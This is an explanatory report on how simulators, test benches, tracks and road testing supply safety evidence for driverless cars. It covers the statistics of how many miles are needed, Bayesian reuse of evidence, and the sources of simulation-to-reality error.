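# Simulation and controlled testing as safety evidence for autonomous systems before deployment

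## What counts as safety evidence, and which test environments produce it?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each action. Driverless cars are the best documented kind, but drones, robots and some software agents also qualify. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) describes the usual design of a driverless car as sense, plan, act. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense the scene. A planner predicts what other road users will do and picks a path, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Some systems instead use a single neural network to turn sensor data directly into commands.

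Developers need to know how an autonomous vehicle behaves in danger before they release it. Ordinary driving is a poor way to find out, because dangerous situations are rare and other people on the road are at risk while the developer waits for one. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, cite a need for hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. So most of the evidence comes from simulators, test benches and closed tracks, where engineers can stage dangerous situations as often as they like. Staged situations differ from real ones, though, and how much the difference matters depends on what the test is for.

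### A car cuts in

Take a car that drives itself along a motorway. Another car, going more slowly, moves into its lane just ahead. Three numbers describe most of what follows: the gap *d* between the cars at that moment, the closing speed *v*, and the reaction delay *τ* before the automated car starts to brake. Suppose the other car holds its speed and the automated car brakes at a constant rate *a*. The gap shrinks by *vτ* during the delay and by a further *v*²/(2*a*) during the braking, so the cars collide if

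*d* < *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*).

With a gap of 20 metres, a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the braking takes 8.3 metres. A delay of 1.0 second before braking leaves 1.7 metres to spare, while a delay of 1.2 seconds results in a low-speed collision at about 2 metres per second. The initial time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is 2 seconds in both cases.

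The cut-in is a scenario, which is a description of a situation over time, including the place, the conditions, the other actors and what they do. Its exposure is how often it occurs in real operation, per kilometre, hour or encounter. The system under test is the autonomous system, or the part of it, whose safety is in question, such as the whole car or only the planner. The gap and closing speed describe the traffic, but the delay is a property of the car, so a tester who enters a value for it is assuming part of what the test is meant to find out.

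The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and traffic, for which the makers designed the system. Testing a cut-in on an icy road provides little evidence about the safety of a car that its makers restrict to dry roads, provided the car does stay off ice.

A safety requirement states what the system must achieve or avoid, here that the two cars do not touch. Requirements can also concern overall risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, counts a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The regulation uses "failure" only for a component or system that stops behaving as intended because of a fault. In testing statistics, a failure is any violation of the stated requirement.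 This includes a car hitting the merging vehicle because its software recognised the vehicle too late, even if every part was in working order.

### From a test result to a safety claim

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. They use "testing evidence" for anything observed in a test, such as behaviour, logs, measurements or coverage figures, that someone then relies on to judge safety or decide on a release. A log supports a conclusion about safety only once someone explains the connection. Developers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first international rules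 for driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, are also based on safety cases.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly, so the writer breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one. For the motorway car, one of these might be that it avoids a collision in every cut-in with a time to collision above 2 seconds, and the evidence could be ten thousand simulated runs. In the argument, the writer then has to explain why runs of a simulated car are evidence about the real one.

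Bloomfield and colleagues also ask the writer to list "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a track run in which the car struck a dummy. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim, such as the possibility that the simulated brakes might act sooner than the real ones. Most objections to simulated evidence are undercutting, which makes them easy to raise and hard to settle, because the objector need not produce a crash. Even a well-built case requires a judgement about its top-level claim. One expert interviewed by Song and colleagues structured his evidence this way and still found it hard to say what "safe enough" should mean.

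### Finding faults and estimating a probability

Engineers test both to find faults and to estimate how often a system will fail, and the two purposes call for different test situations. To find faults in how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in front of it, engineers choose short gaps and high closing speeds. Even a single collision is useful if it leads them to a defect, and they don't yet need to know how often such cut-ins happen. Because they choose the cut-ins without regard to frequency, they can't treat the share that end in collision as a crash rate. If a car collides in 300 of 1,000 deliberately difficult cut-ins, that does not imply it will crash in 30% of the cut-ins it meets on the road.

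An estimate of the failure probability needs a stated distribution of situations. Let 1{failure} equal 1 if the system violates the requirement in a run and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the expected value of that quantity over situations drawn at random from real operation:

*p* = E[1{failure}].

If *k* of *n* independent runs end in failure, *k*/*n* estimates *p*, the probability of failure in a single run. Multiplying *p* by the exposure, which is how often the car meets the scenario, gives a failure rate on the road. If the car meets two cut-ins per 100 kilometres, the expected number of cut-in collisions over that distance is 2*p*.

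In a simulator, two things change. The situations come from a distribution *Q* that the engineers chose instead of the distribution *P* of real traffic, and the outcome is that of the simulated car. Write *S* for the simulated outcome and *R* for the real outcome of the same situation, each 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The error in the simulated estimate then splits into two parts:

E_*Q*[*S*] − E_*P*[*R*] = (E_*Q*[*S*] − E_*P*[*S*]) + (E_*P*[*S*] − E_*P*[*R*]).

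The first bracket is the effect of the wrong mix of situations. The second comes from the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what happens in the corresponding real situation.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two errors combine. The closing speed stays at 10 metres per second, but the simulated car reacts in 1.0 second and the real one in 1.2. The simulated car therefore crashes at gaps below 18.3 metres and the real car at gaps below 20.3. The engineers test gaps spread evenly from 10 to 50 metres, while real gaps are spread evenly from 15 to 115. The simulator gives a failure probability of 20.8%, but the true figure is 5.3%. The wrong mix of gaps adds 17.5 percentage points and the optimistic reaction time subtracts 2, so the estimate is too high even though the simulated car reacts faster than the real one. If the engineers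 correct only the mix, the estimate falls to 3.3%, which is too low. More runs would make either estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Between 18.3 and 20.3 metres, the simulated car passes the test and the real one crashes. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this error false confidence. The opposite error, a simulated failure that does not occur in reality, is a false alarm, and it leads engineers to investigate quirks of the simulator instead of defects in the car. The second bracket of the equation equals the probability of a false alarm minus the probability of false confidence. Because the two errors can cancel out, a simulator can get the overall failure rate exactly right and still be wrong about which cut-ins end in failure, which makes it little use for repairing the car.

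Two real cut-ins with the same gap and closing speed can end differently because the tyres, the light and the computer's timing vary slightly from run to run. *R* therefore becomes a probability for each described situation. One simulated run and one real run can disagree by chance even if the simulator has no error, so testers have to repeat both to tell chance from simulator error.

### Open loop and closed loop

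In an open-loop test, the tester fixes the inputs in advance. She might play a recorded cut-in to the perception software and note when it first detects the merging car. If the software calls for braking, the next frame still comes from the recording. *Closed-Loop Testing* (Herzner and Gonzalez-Arjona, 2019) describes a closed-loop test as one in which the output of the system under test goes back into the test environment. When the software calls for braking in such a test, the car slows, and the next image shows the other car further away than it would otherwise have been.

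An open-loop test can thus measure part of the reaction delay but cannot simulate the collision. *Advantages and Challenges of Closed-Loop HIL Testing for Commercial and Off-Highway Vehicles* (2009) describes open-loop tests as sufficient in most cases for diagnosing a controller's hardware, but says that testing most controller software requires a simulated vehicle that responds. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point to experiments in which tests on recorded data and tests with feedback identified different inputs as causing failures. A small steering error may look harmless on a recording but, with feedback, steadily carry the car out of its lane.

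### From the computer model to the public road

Engineers name most test environments after the part that is "in the loop" with a simulator. The table gives the usual arrangement, from least to most physical.

| Environment | Driving software and computer | Vehicle motion | Sensor input | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | a model of the driving logic | simulated | simulated | simulated |
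| Software-in-the-loop | real software on a development computer | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | real software on real control hardware | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real | real | simulated | mostly simulated |
| Mixed reality | real | real | real, with virtual objects added | real, virtual or both |
| Test track | real | real | real | dummies, or vehicles following a script |
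| Supervised road operation | real | real | real | real |

The labels are less precise than the table suggests. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the labels do not specify which parts are real, and record six components separately: scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation, and the control computer with its software. For example, in an earlier experiment with a small model car, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*) ran the driving software on a workstation even in their "real-world" runs, to keep the delays comparable between environments. That was sensible for their purpose, but those runs did not test a computer on board the car.

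More realistic test environments are not necessarily better. The experts Song and colleagues interviewed chose environments by the evidence they needed, and often went back to an earlier one when the software changed. A simulator that is good enough for testing the planner may be useless for testing a camera.

Model-in-the-loop testing replaces even the driving logic with a model. The cut-in inequality is a very small example. Engineers control everything and can test thousands of gaps and speeds in moments, which is enough to find out whether a braking rule works in principle. But they also choose the reaction delay, so they cannot learn the real system's delay from the test.

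Software-in-the-loop testing runs the actual driving code in a simulated world, and the tests are still repeatable and easy to run in parallel. The simulator determines how much of the code is tested. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) excludes purely numerical and two-dimensional simulators because they cannot test an entire system that takes in raw sensor data. Software-in-the-loop tests cannot examine hardware faults or the timing of the car's own computer. The tested code may also differ slightly from the code that ships. A senior engineer told Song and colleagues that neural networks can behave differently after developers convert and compress them for a vehicle's limited computer.

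Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the car's real control unit to the simulation. Interface boards turn the simulated state into the voltages and data messages that the unit would receive in a car. The simulation must run in real time, because a late step would add a delay that no real car has. IEEE's *Hardware-in-the-loop simulation* gives a typical limit of 0.1 to 1 millisecond per step. Engineers can also inject faults, for instance by cutting a sensor signal halfway through another car's cut-in. They can measure how long the control unit takes to order braking, but the tyres and brakes are still simulated.

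In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car responds to simulated traffic. In the model-car experiment, motion-capture cameras located the car 100 times a second and sent its position to a simulator. The simulator rendered the view from that position, and the driving software used that view to control the car's real motors and steering. The car physically brakes and steers but cannot collide with the simulated traffic. Because the sensor input is synthetic, the test cannot show how a real camera performs in low sun.

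Mixed reality keeps the live camera picture and inserts only selected objects. The experimenters blended virtual obstacles into the image pixel by pixel. For the depth sensor, they used the nearer of the real and virtual readings at each point, so that a virtual obstacle hid whatever was behind it. The background, lighting and sensor noise are real, but the inserted car is computer-generated, and how realistically its paint reflects light depends on the renderer.

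Track tests put a complete, real car in front of staged hazards. *A Method for Classifying Test Bench Configurations in a Scenario-Based Test Approach* (2019) lists the usual substitutes: a balloon vehicle for the other car, a robot at the steering wheel, and a wetted lane for rain. Testers know where every object is and how it moves, so they can check what the car perceived against what was there. They can vary the gap and the closing speed, but each run takes time and equipment, so they can cover only a small fraction of the cases a simulator can. A balloon vehicle also doesn't perfectly reproduce a real car, especially to the sensors.

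Supervised operation puts the system on public roads with a safety driver ready to take over. The conditions are real, including people who do things that nobody thought to script. The testers choose the route and the hour but not the events, and may drive for weeks without a close cut-in. They also have less ground truth to check the system against than in more controlled tests. Slides by Spence list "few external knowns" for this kind of test. Its outputs include testers' notes and disengagements, which are the moments when the automated system hands over or the driver takes over. Disengagements are hard to interpret because the driver's action can hide what the system would have done. If the driver brakes because a merging car looks too close, nobody observes whether the system would have braked in time, and the testers usually have to go back to a simulator to find out.

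## How much testing would show that a system is safe?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each run, the runs are independent, and testers draw them from real operation. The chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

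*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true probability were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%. "95% confidence" means only this, not that the system has a 95% probability of being safe.

Ten thousand simulated cut-ins without a collision put the failure probability below about 0.0003 per cut-in. At two cut-ins per 100 kilometres, that still allows about one collision every 170,000 kilometres, whereas American drivers have a reported crash of any kind about once every 850,000 kilometres. This bound also assumes a perfect simulator and a realistic mix of gaps between vehicles.

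### Counting deaths per mile

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula, counting each mile driven as one run. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles (440 million kilometres) that must be driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, but putting that many on the road is close to releasing them.

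Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and a car with one-tenth the rate has a 26% chance. If one death occurs, the total distance required rises to about 435 million miles, using the same formula extended to allow for that death.

Passing would show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better takes far more driving, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. If the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it would cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by 6 or 7, so a gap of 11 is barely enough to show an improvement at 95% confidence, and half the time the car's count will be too high to show it. Kalra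 and Paddock calculate that it takes 11 billion miles to raise the chance of success from 50% to 80%. The gap between the counts grows in proportion to the miles, but the random variation grows only with their square root, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed. For a 5% improvement, they calculate 215 billion miles.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
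|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Testers can measure crash rates much sooner than death rates, but they need a separate argument to show that few crashes means few deaths. The human benchmark is also less certain than it looks in the table. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, and the death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

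### The older argument about software

Aviation faced this problem first. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A computer that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

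That calculation treats the software as a black box with a constant chance of failure on each input. Butler and Finelli also examined two methods that engineers hoped would reduce the testing needed. One, a reliability growth model, fits a curve to the failure rate as programmers fix bugs and extrapolates it. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six stages of debugging. The fitted curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

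The other way is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But different programmers can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Testers also can't confirm independence in a system that must fail very rarely, because the joint failures that cause system failures must be just as rare and so take just as long to observe. The same objection applies to a carmaker that multiplies the failure rates of a camera system and a radar system to estimate how often both will fail together.

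Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, assumed that where society sets numerical limits on risk, software must be shown to meet them. They thought the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour was reasonable, since it still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. In their data from debugging a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less.

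These claims about what testing can demonstrate don't imply that nobody can build such a system. They also depend on an extreme target and on evidence that comes mainly from the failure record. The target is less extreme for cars than for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, human driving results in about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is just outside the range that Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability" (below 10⁻⁷). A car a hundred times safer than a human driver would be well inside that range. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining several kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability an assessor can validate, but they don't think it does so by enough for the most critical systems.

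### What prior evidence can save

Bayesian inference can combine them. The assessor states how probable each failure rate is before the road test (the prior) and updates it with the results (the posterior). But nobody has good grounds for a complete prior, and when the data contain few or no failures, the details an assessor fills in for convenience can determine the answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend, and the method uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable conclusion. In their worked case, a company aims for a death rate *g* of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. She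 wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, with a death rate no higher than *b* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

With no deaths on the road, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. A car slightly worse than a human driver is the unacceptable car that is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each clean mile is slightly more likely for the good car than for the bad one, and *n* clean miles multiply the odds by about exp(*n*(*b* − *g*)). So the number of miles needed is

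*n* = ln(19 / prior odds) / (*b* − *g*).

For odds of 9 to 1, this gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues report these two results, and the other rows below come from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Required increase in the odds | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
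| 95% | none | 0 |
| 90% | 2.1 times | 69 million |
| 50% | 19 times | 273 million |
| 10% | 171 times | 476 million |
| 1% | 1,881 times | 699 million |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence doesn't need the road test, because she already believes more than she set out to show. The case for safety then depends on the grounds for her initial belief, and 90% confidence that an untested car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation, or from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that justifying strong enough priors for cars is still an unsolved problem. *On the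 Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) still lists it as open.

The reduction in required miles also disappears after a failure. By the same theorem, one death raises the requirement at 90% prior confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death is extremely unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car is not safe enough. The lower limit did not affect the requirement when there were no deaths.

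Being conservative is also difficult, because a prior that is the worst case for one measure of safety can be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with operational data. They consider a safety monitor that either lets the car's plan go ahead or intervenes. If the log counts the monitor's errors without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, even an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously can end up overconfident.

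### After an update or a move

All these calculations assume that the car and its conditions stay the same, but developers update the software throughout testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a system less reliable by any amount, so the old version's record doesn't limit how bad the new one might be. Growth models don't help much with this problem. The 2019 paper fitted several to 51 months of reports from Waymo, the driverless car company that began as a Google project, and the best of them predicted about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such forecasts are useful for planning tests, but they can't show that the latest version is safe, because a harmful update doesn't affect them until failures start to appear.

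An assessor can keep some of the old evidence only with a reason to think that the new version is no worse. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million death-free miles of the worked case. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, all of A's miles count for B, and B needs none of its own. Zhao and colleagues calculate conservatively that B must drive about 19 million further miles if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves from city A to city B.

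B needs 170 million miles, while A needed only 69 million with no earlier record, because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that A met the goal. For B, she has only the comparison with A. Past a certain point, more clean miles for A even weaken the case for B. The least favourable explanation of an excellent record is that A is extraordinarily safe, and B could be much worse than A without the record showing it.

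Other assumptions can also let an assessor reuse earlier evidence after a software update or a move to a new city. If a separate backup system prevents most accidents and the update doesn't change it, the overall failure rate may change little. This is approximate, because new driving software makes different mistakes, and the backup may handle those less well. For a new city, the assessor can keep the old failure probability for each scenario and change only the exposure, for example by doubling it for cut-ins if they are twice as common there. That works if drivers in the new city leave the same gaps when they cut in, and it gives no estimate for situations that never occurred in the old city.

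Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to release cars in stages. A small fleet limits the risk at first, and its safe operation then provides evidence for releasing a larger one. This approach requires less evidence before the first release, but it means doing some of the testing on the public.

### What simulation would have to add

Butler and Finelli made an exception to their argument for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested on each one quickly. Testing could show that such systems meet even extreme targets. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the aviation target would take 16 days. They didn't pursue this exception because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. A driverless car's computer handles inputs just as often, but the car rarely meets dangerous situations, and a simulator can skip the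 uneventful driving between them.

The main obstacle for developers is therefore the lack of a reason to count a simulated mile as a real one, rather than the number of miles. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 36 times the RAND figure, and driven more than 20 million on roads. Methods that concentrate on rare failures can make each run more informative. But more runs do not correct a simulator's bias. As Zhao and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper, a small sample of real driving will seldom expose that bias, because when failures are rare the sample will usually contain none.

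Simulated evidence that raised an assessor's confidence from 10% to 90% would save about 400 million road miles, but it would have to multiply the odds that the car is safe by 81. Suppose the simulator has a probability *s* of passing the bad car however long it runs, because its model of the sensors or the traffic leaves out whatever makes that car crash. A clean simulated record can then multiply the odds by at most 1/*s*, so a factor of 81 requires *s* to be no more than about 1.2%. If *s* is 10%, even an endless run of clean simulated miles raises the assessor's confidence only from 10% to 53%, and she still needs about 263 million death-free miles on the road.

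## How is a simulated environment built, and where do its errors come from?

A simulator's omissions and errors depend on how engineers build it. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies, distinguish six components, and any of them can contain errors. The table uses the earlier example of a cut-in at 20 metres, in which the simulated car reacts after 1.0 second and stops closing the gap with 1.7 metres to spare. Each row adds one invented error.

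| Component | Usual model | Example of an error | Real outcome of the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road and weather) | a digital map, with settings for surface, light and rain | The map is flat, but the road slopes down by 5%, which weakens the braking by about 0.5 m/s² | 0.9 metres to spare |
| Actors (other road users) | recorded paths, driving rules or a learned model | The simulated driver holds her speed after merging, but the real one brakes gently at 1 m/s² | collision at about 5 m/s |
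| Perception (what the sensors deliver) | rendered images and calculated lidar or radar echoes | Spray hides the real vehicle for six more camera frames, at 30 frames per second | collision at about 2 m/s |
| Localization (the car's estimate of its own position) | the exact position, sometimes with added noise | The real estimate is half a metre off, so the software notices 0.5 seconds late that the vehicle is entering its lane | collision at about 6 m/s |
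| Actuation (steering, brakes and tyres) | equations of motion with measured or assumed values | The simulated brakes work at full force at once, but the real ones take 0.3 seconds to build up | 0.2 metres to spare |
| Computing and control | the driving software on a development computer | The car's own computer takes 0.1 seconds longer | 0.7 metres to spare |

Neither the slope nor the slow brakes alone change the pass/fail result, but together they cause a collision at between 2 and 3 metres per second. Engineers who check one component at a time can therefore judge each error harmless and become falsely confident.

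Researchers have studied some of these components far more than others. Of the 235 studies, 84 address perception alone and 15 address only the behaviour of other road users. Seven include localization among their research targets, but none treats it as a main aspect of the gap. Only two model the timing of the car's computer, although Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a small timing error can reverse the test result if the car is close to a braking threshold, while better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged.

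### Replaying recorded drives

The easiest way to get realistic traffic is to record it. A test car logs the position of every vehicle around it, and the simulator moves copies of those vehicles along the same paths while the software under test drives. The speeds, gaps and odd driving habits are real, and nobody has to model how people drive.

But the copies don't react when the tested car does something the recorded car didn't. Suppose the recorded car avoided the merging vehicle by changing lanes, and the driver 20 metres behind kept the same speed. The tested software instead stays in its lane and slows by 10 metres per second. The copy of the following car keeps to its recorded path and hits the tested car from behind less than 3 seconds after the braking starts. A real driver would probably have braked, so the collision is a false alarm.

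Replay can also hide a danger. Suppose the recorded car stayed close to the vehicle in front, so a driver in the next lane decided not to cut in. The tested car is more cautious and leaves a long gap, which a real driver would move into. In the replay, the other driver stays in her lane as she did in the recording, so the car is not tested against the cut-in.

Both problems grow as the tested car departs further from the recorded drive, so replay is more reliable over a few seconds than over a few minutes. Researchers still use replay with the newest simulators. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a neural network generates the images that the driving software sees, but the other road users follow their recorded paths, and each run starts 1.2 seconds before the event of interest. To check that the simulation itself was not causing failures, the researchers played back the human driver's own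 path, which completed all 90 events. This helps rule out false alarms, but it can't show whether the other vehicles' lack of reaction matters, because their paths already fit what the human driver did.

### Traffic that reacts

Traffic engineers have simulated reacting drivers for decades. In a program such as SUMO, a car-following rule sets each car's acceleration based on its speed, the gap to the car ahead, and how fast that gap is closing. Other rules set when the car changes lanes and how large a gap it needs to enter a junction. So if the tested car brakes, the car behind it brakes too.

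Such rules are weak because they describe sensible, rather similar drivers. If every simulated driver waits for a safe gap before merging, the tested car will rarely meet a cut-in at 15 metres, and a low collision rate may only show that the simulated drivers were cautious.

*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) replaces the rules with measured frequencies. For a given situation on a multilane highway, such as a certain speed and gap, the program draws an action at random, weighted by how often recorded drivers chose it. This brings back the variety, but small errors accumulate. If simulated drivers brake slightly too late, the gaps become slightly too short, and the program must draw the next action for a situation that is rarer in the recordings and so modeled less well. After some minutes the simulated traffic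 may no longer resemble real traffic.

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) at the University of Michigan tried to solve this problem by training a neural network, NeuralNDE, to drive every vehicle in a simulation of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor. Roadside sensors had recorded each vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second. The network uses the last two seconds of movement of up to 32 vehicles to predict a probability distribution for where each will go next. The simulator draws from these distributions, moves all the vehicles forward by 0.4 seconds and repeats the process. During training, a second network learns to distinguish simulated paths from real ones, and the first learns to produce paths that the second can't distinguish from real ones. This discourages the first network from drifting into unrealistic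 behaviour, such as leaving the road.

By itself, the network produced far too many crashes. Almost all its training data showed ordinary driving, so its small errors mattered most in tight situations, where it had seen few examples. Yan and colleagues therefore added a safety network, which pushes two vehicles apart when they are about to collide, and a filter, which decides at random whether to let a predicted crash happen or to send it to the safety network. They tuned the filter by repeated simulation. If it lets through a share *p* of predicted crashes and the simulated crash rate comes out at *c*, while the real rate is *c**, the next share is

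*p* × *c**/*c*.

If the simulation produces four times as many crashes as it should, the filter lets through a quarter of them. The researchers then set that share separately for each type of crash, so that the mix of rear-end, sideswipe and other crashes matched police reports from 2016 to 2020.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, the vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. This agreement shows that the tuning worked, but not that the model could predict the crash rate of a roundabout where nobody had counted the crashes. The match in crash types also comes from tuning. Quantities that the filter was not tuned to reproduce are better evidence, such as crash severity, how much space drivers leave when they give way, and how narrowly vehicles miss each other. Yan and colleagues report a close match on all of these, and a clear improvement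 over SUMO in modelling how drivers give way.

Even those comparisons come from the roundabout whose traffic trained the network. At a second roundabout, in Germany, the team could check only normal driving. It also simulated a small road network with an intersection and a roundabout, but the "ground truth" there was traffic from SUMO, so the experiment tested whether the method can imitate another simulator. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that people may drive differently near an automated car. More data on human traffic can't solve this problem, because a tester needs to know how often people cut in front of that car in particular.

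### Simulating the sensors

A traffic model gives only the positions of the vehicles. To test how a car recognises a merging vehicle, the simulator also has to produce what the car's cameras, lidar and radar would record.

The traditional approach is to model the physics. A simulated lidar follows each laser pulse to the first surface it meets, calculates the strength of the echo from the distance, the reflectivity and the weather, and drops echoes that are too weak to detect. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 28 studies that model sensors this way, half of them for lidar. Engineers can inspect every assumption in such a model and check it against measurements. But the model includes only the effects that somebody thought to include. If nobody has modelled the spray behind the merging vehicle's wheels, the simulated lidar will detect the vehicle on a wet road as if there were no spray.

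Neural reconstruction starts from a recorded drive instead, so engineers don't have to model every wall and puddle by hand. In one common method, Gaussian splatting, a program represents the scene as a very large number of small, coloured, translucent blobs. It adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until pictures of the blobs match the recorded camera images. It can then render the scene from places where the camera never was.

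The rendering is reliable only near the recorded route. If the tested car brakes in its lane, the new viewpoints are close to the old ones. If it swerves onto the hard shoulder, it may see a vehicle from a side that no camera recorded, and the program has nothing to base the picture on. Waymo (2026), announcing its own generative simulator, says reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) also gives this as a reason for building a generative model. Both companies have an interest in stressing the older method's limits, but this limit follows from how the method works.

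### Generative world models

A generative world model is a neural network trained on many hours of video to produce the next images of a scene. It can generate things the cameras never recorded, which makes it more flexible than a reconstruction but harder to check.

NVIDIA's OmniDreams shows how such a model works inside a test. The researchers further trained a general video model on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. At each step, the driving software chooses an action, and a separate program updates the state of the scene, which is a simple drawing of lane lines, signs and a box for each road user. The video model turns the drawing into realistic camera frames, using the preceding frames and a written description of the weather and light. The driving software then receives the frames and chooses its next action.

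The system in the OmniDreams report receives the paths of other road users in advance from an outside source, such as a recorded drive, although the abstract describes a "reactive environment" with "unpredictable dynamic agent behaviors". OmniDreams can generate the details of how a pedestrian's legs move, but it doesn't determine whether a driver cuts in. If a tester supplies recorded paths, the images look very realistic, but the traffic has all the flaws of replay.

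NVIDIA measured the one-camera version at 68 frames a second on a single processor. It generates frames in batches of eight, and the four-camera version in batches of 16. If each frame represents a thirtieth of a second, as in the training videos, eight frames cover 0.27 seconds, during which the software's latest decision can't change what it sees. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 2.7 metres in that time, more than the 1.7-metre margin in the example. Testers would need to check whether the batches add to the car's apparent reaction delay. NVIDIA also reports a fall in collisions from 6.9% to 4.2% in a driving benchmark, but this preliminary result is for a driving model it built from OmniDreams and doesn't measure how closely the simulator matches reality.

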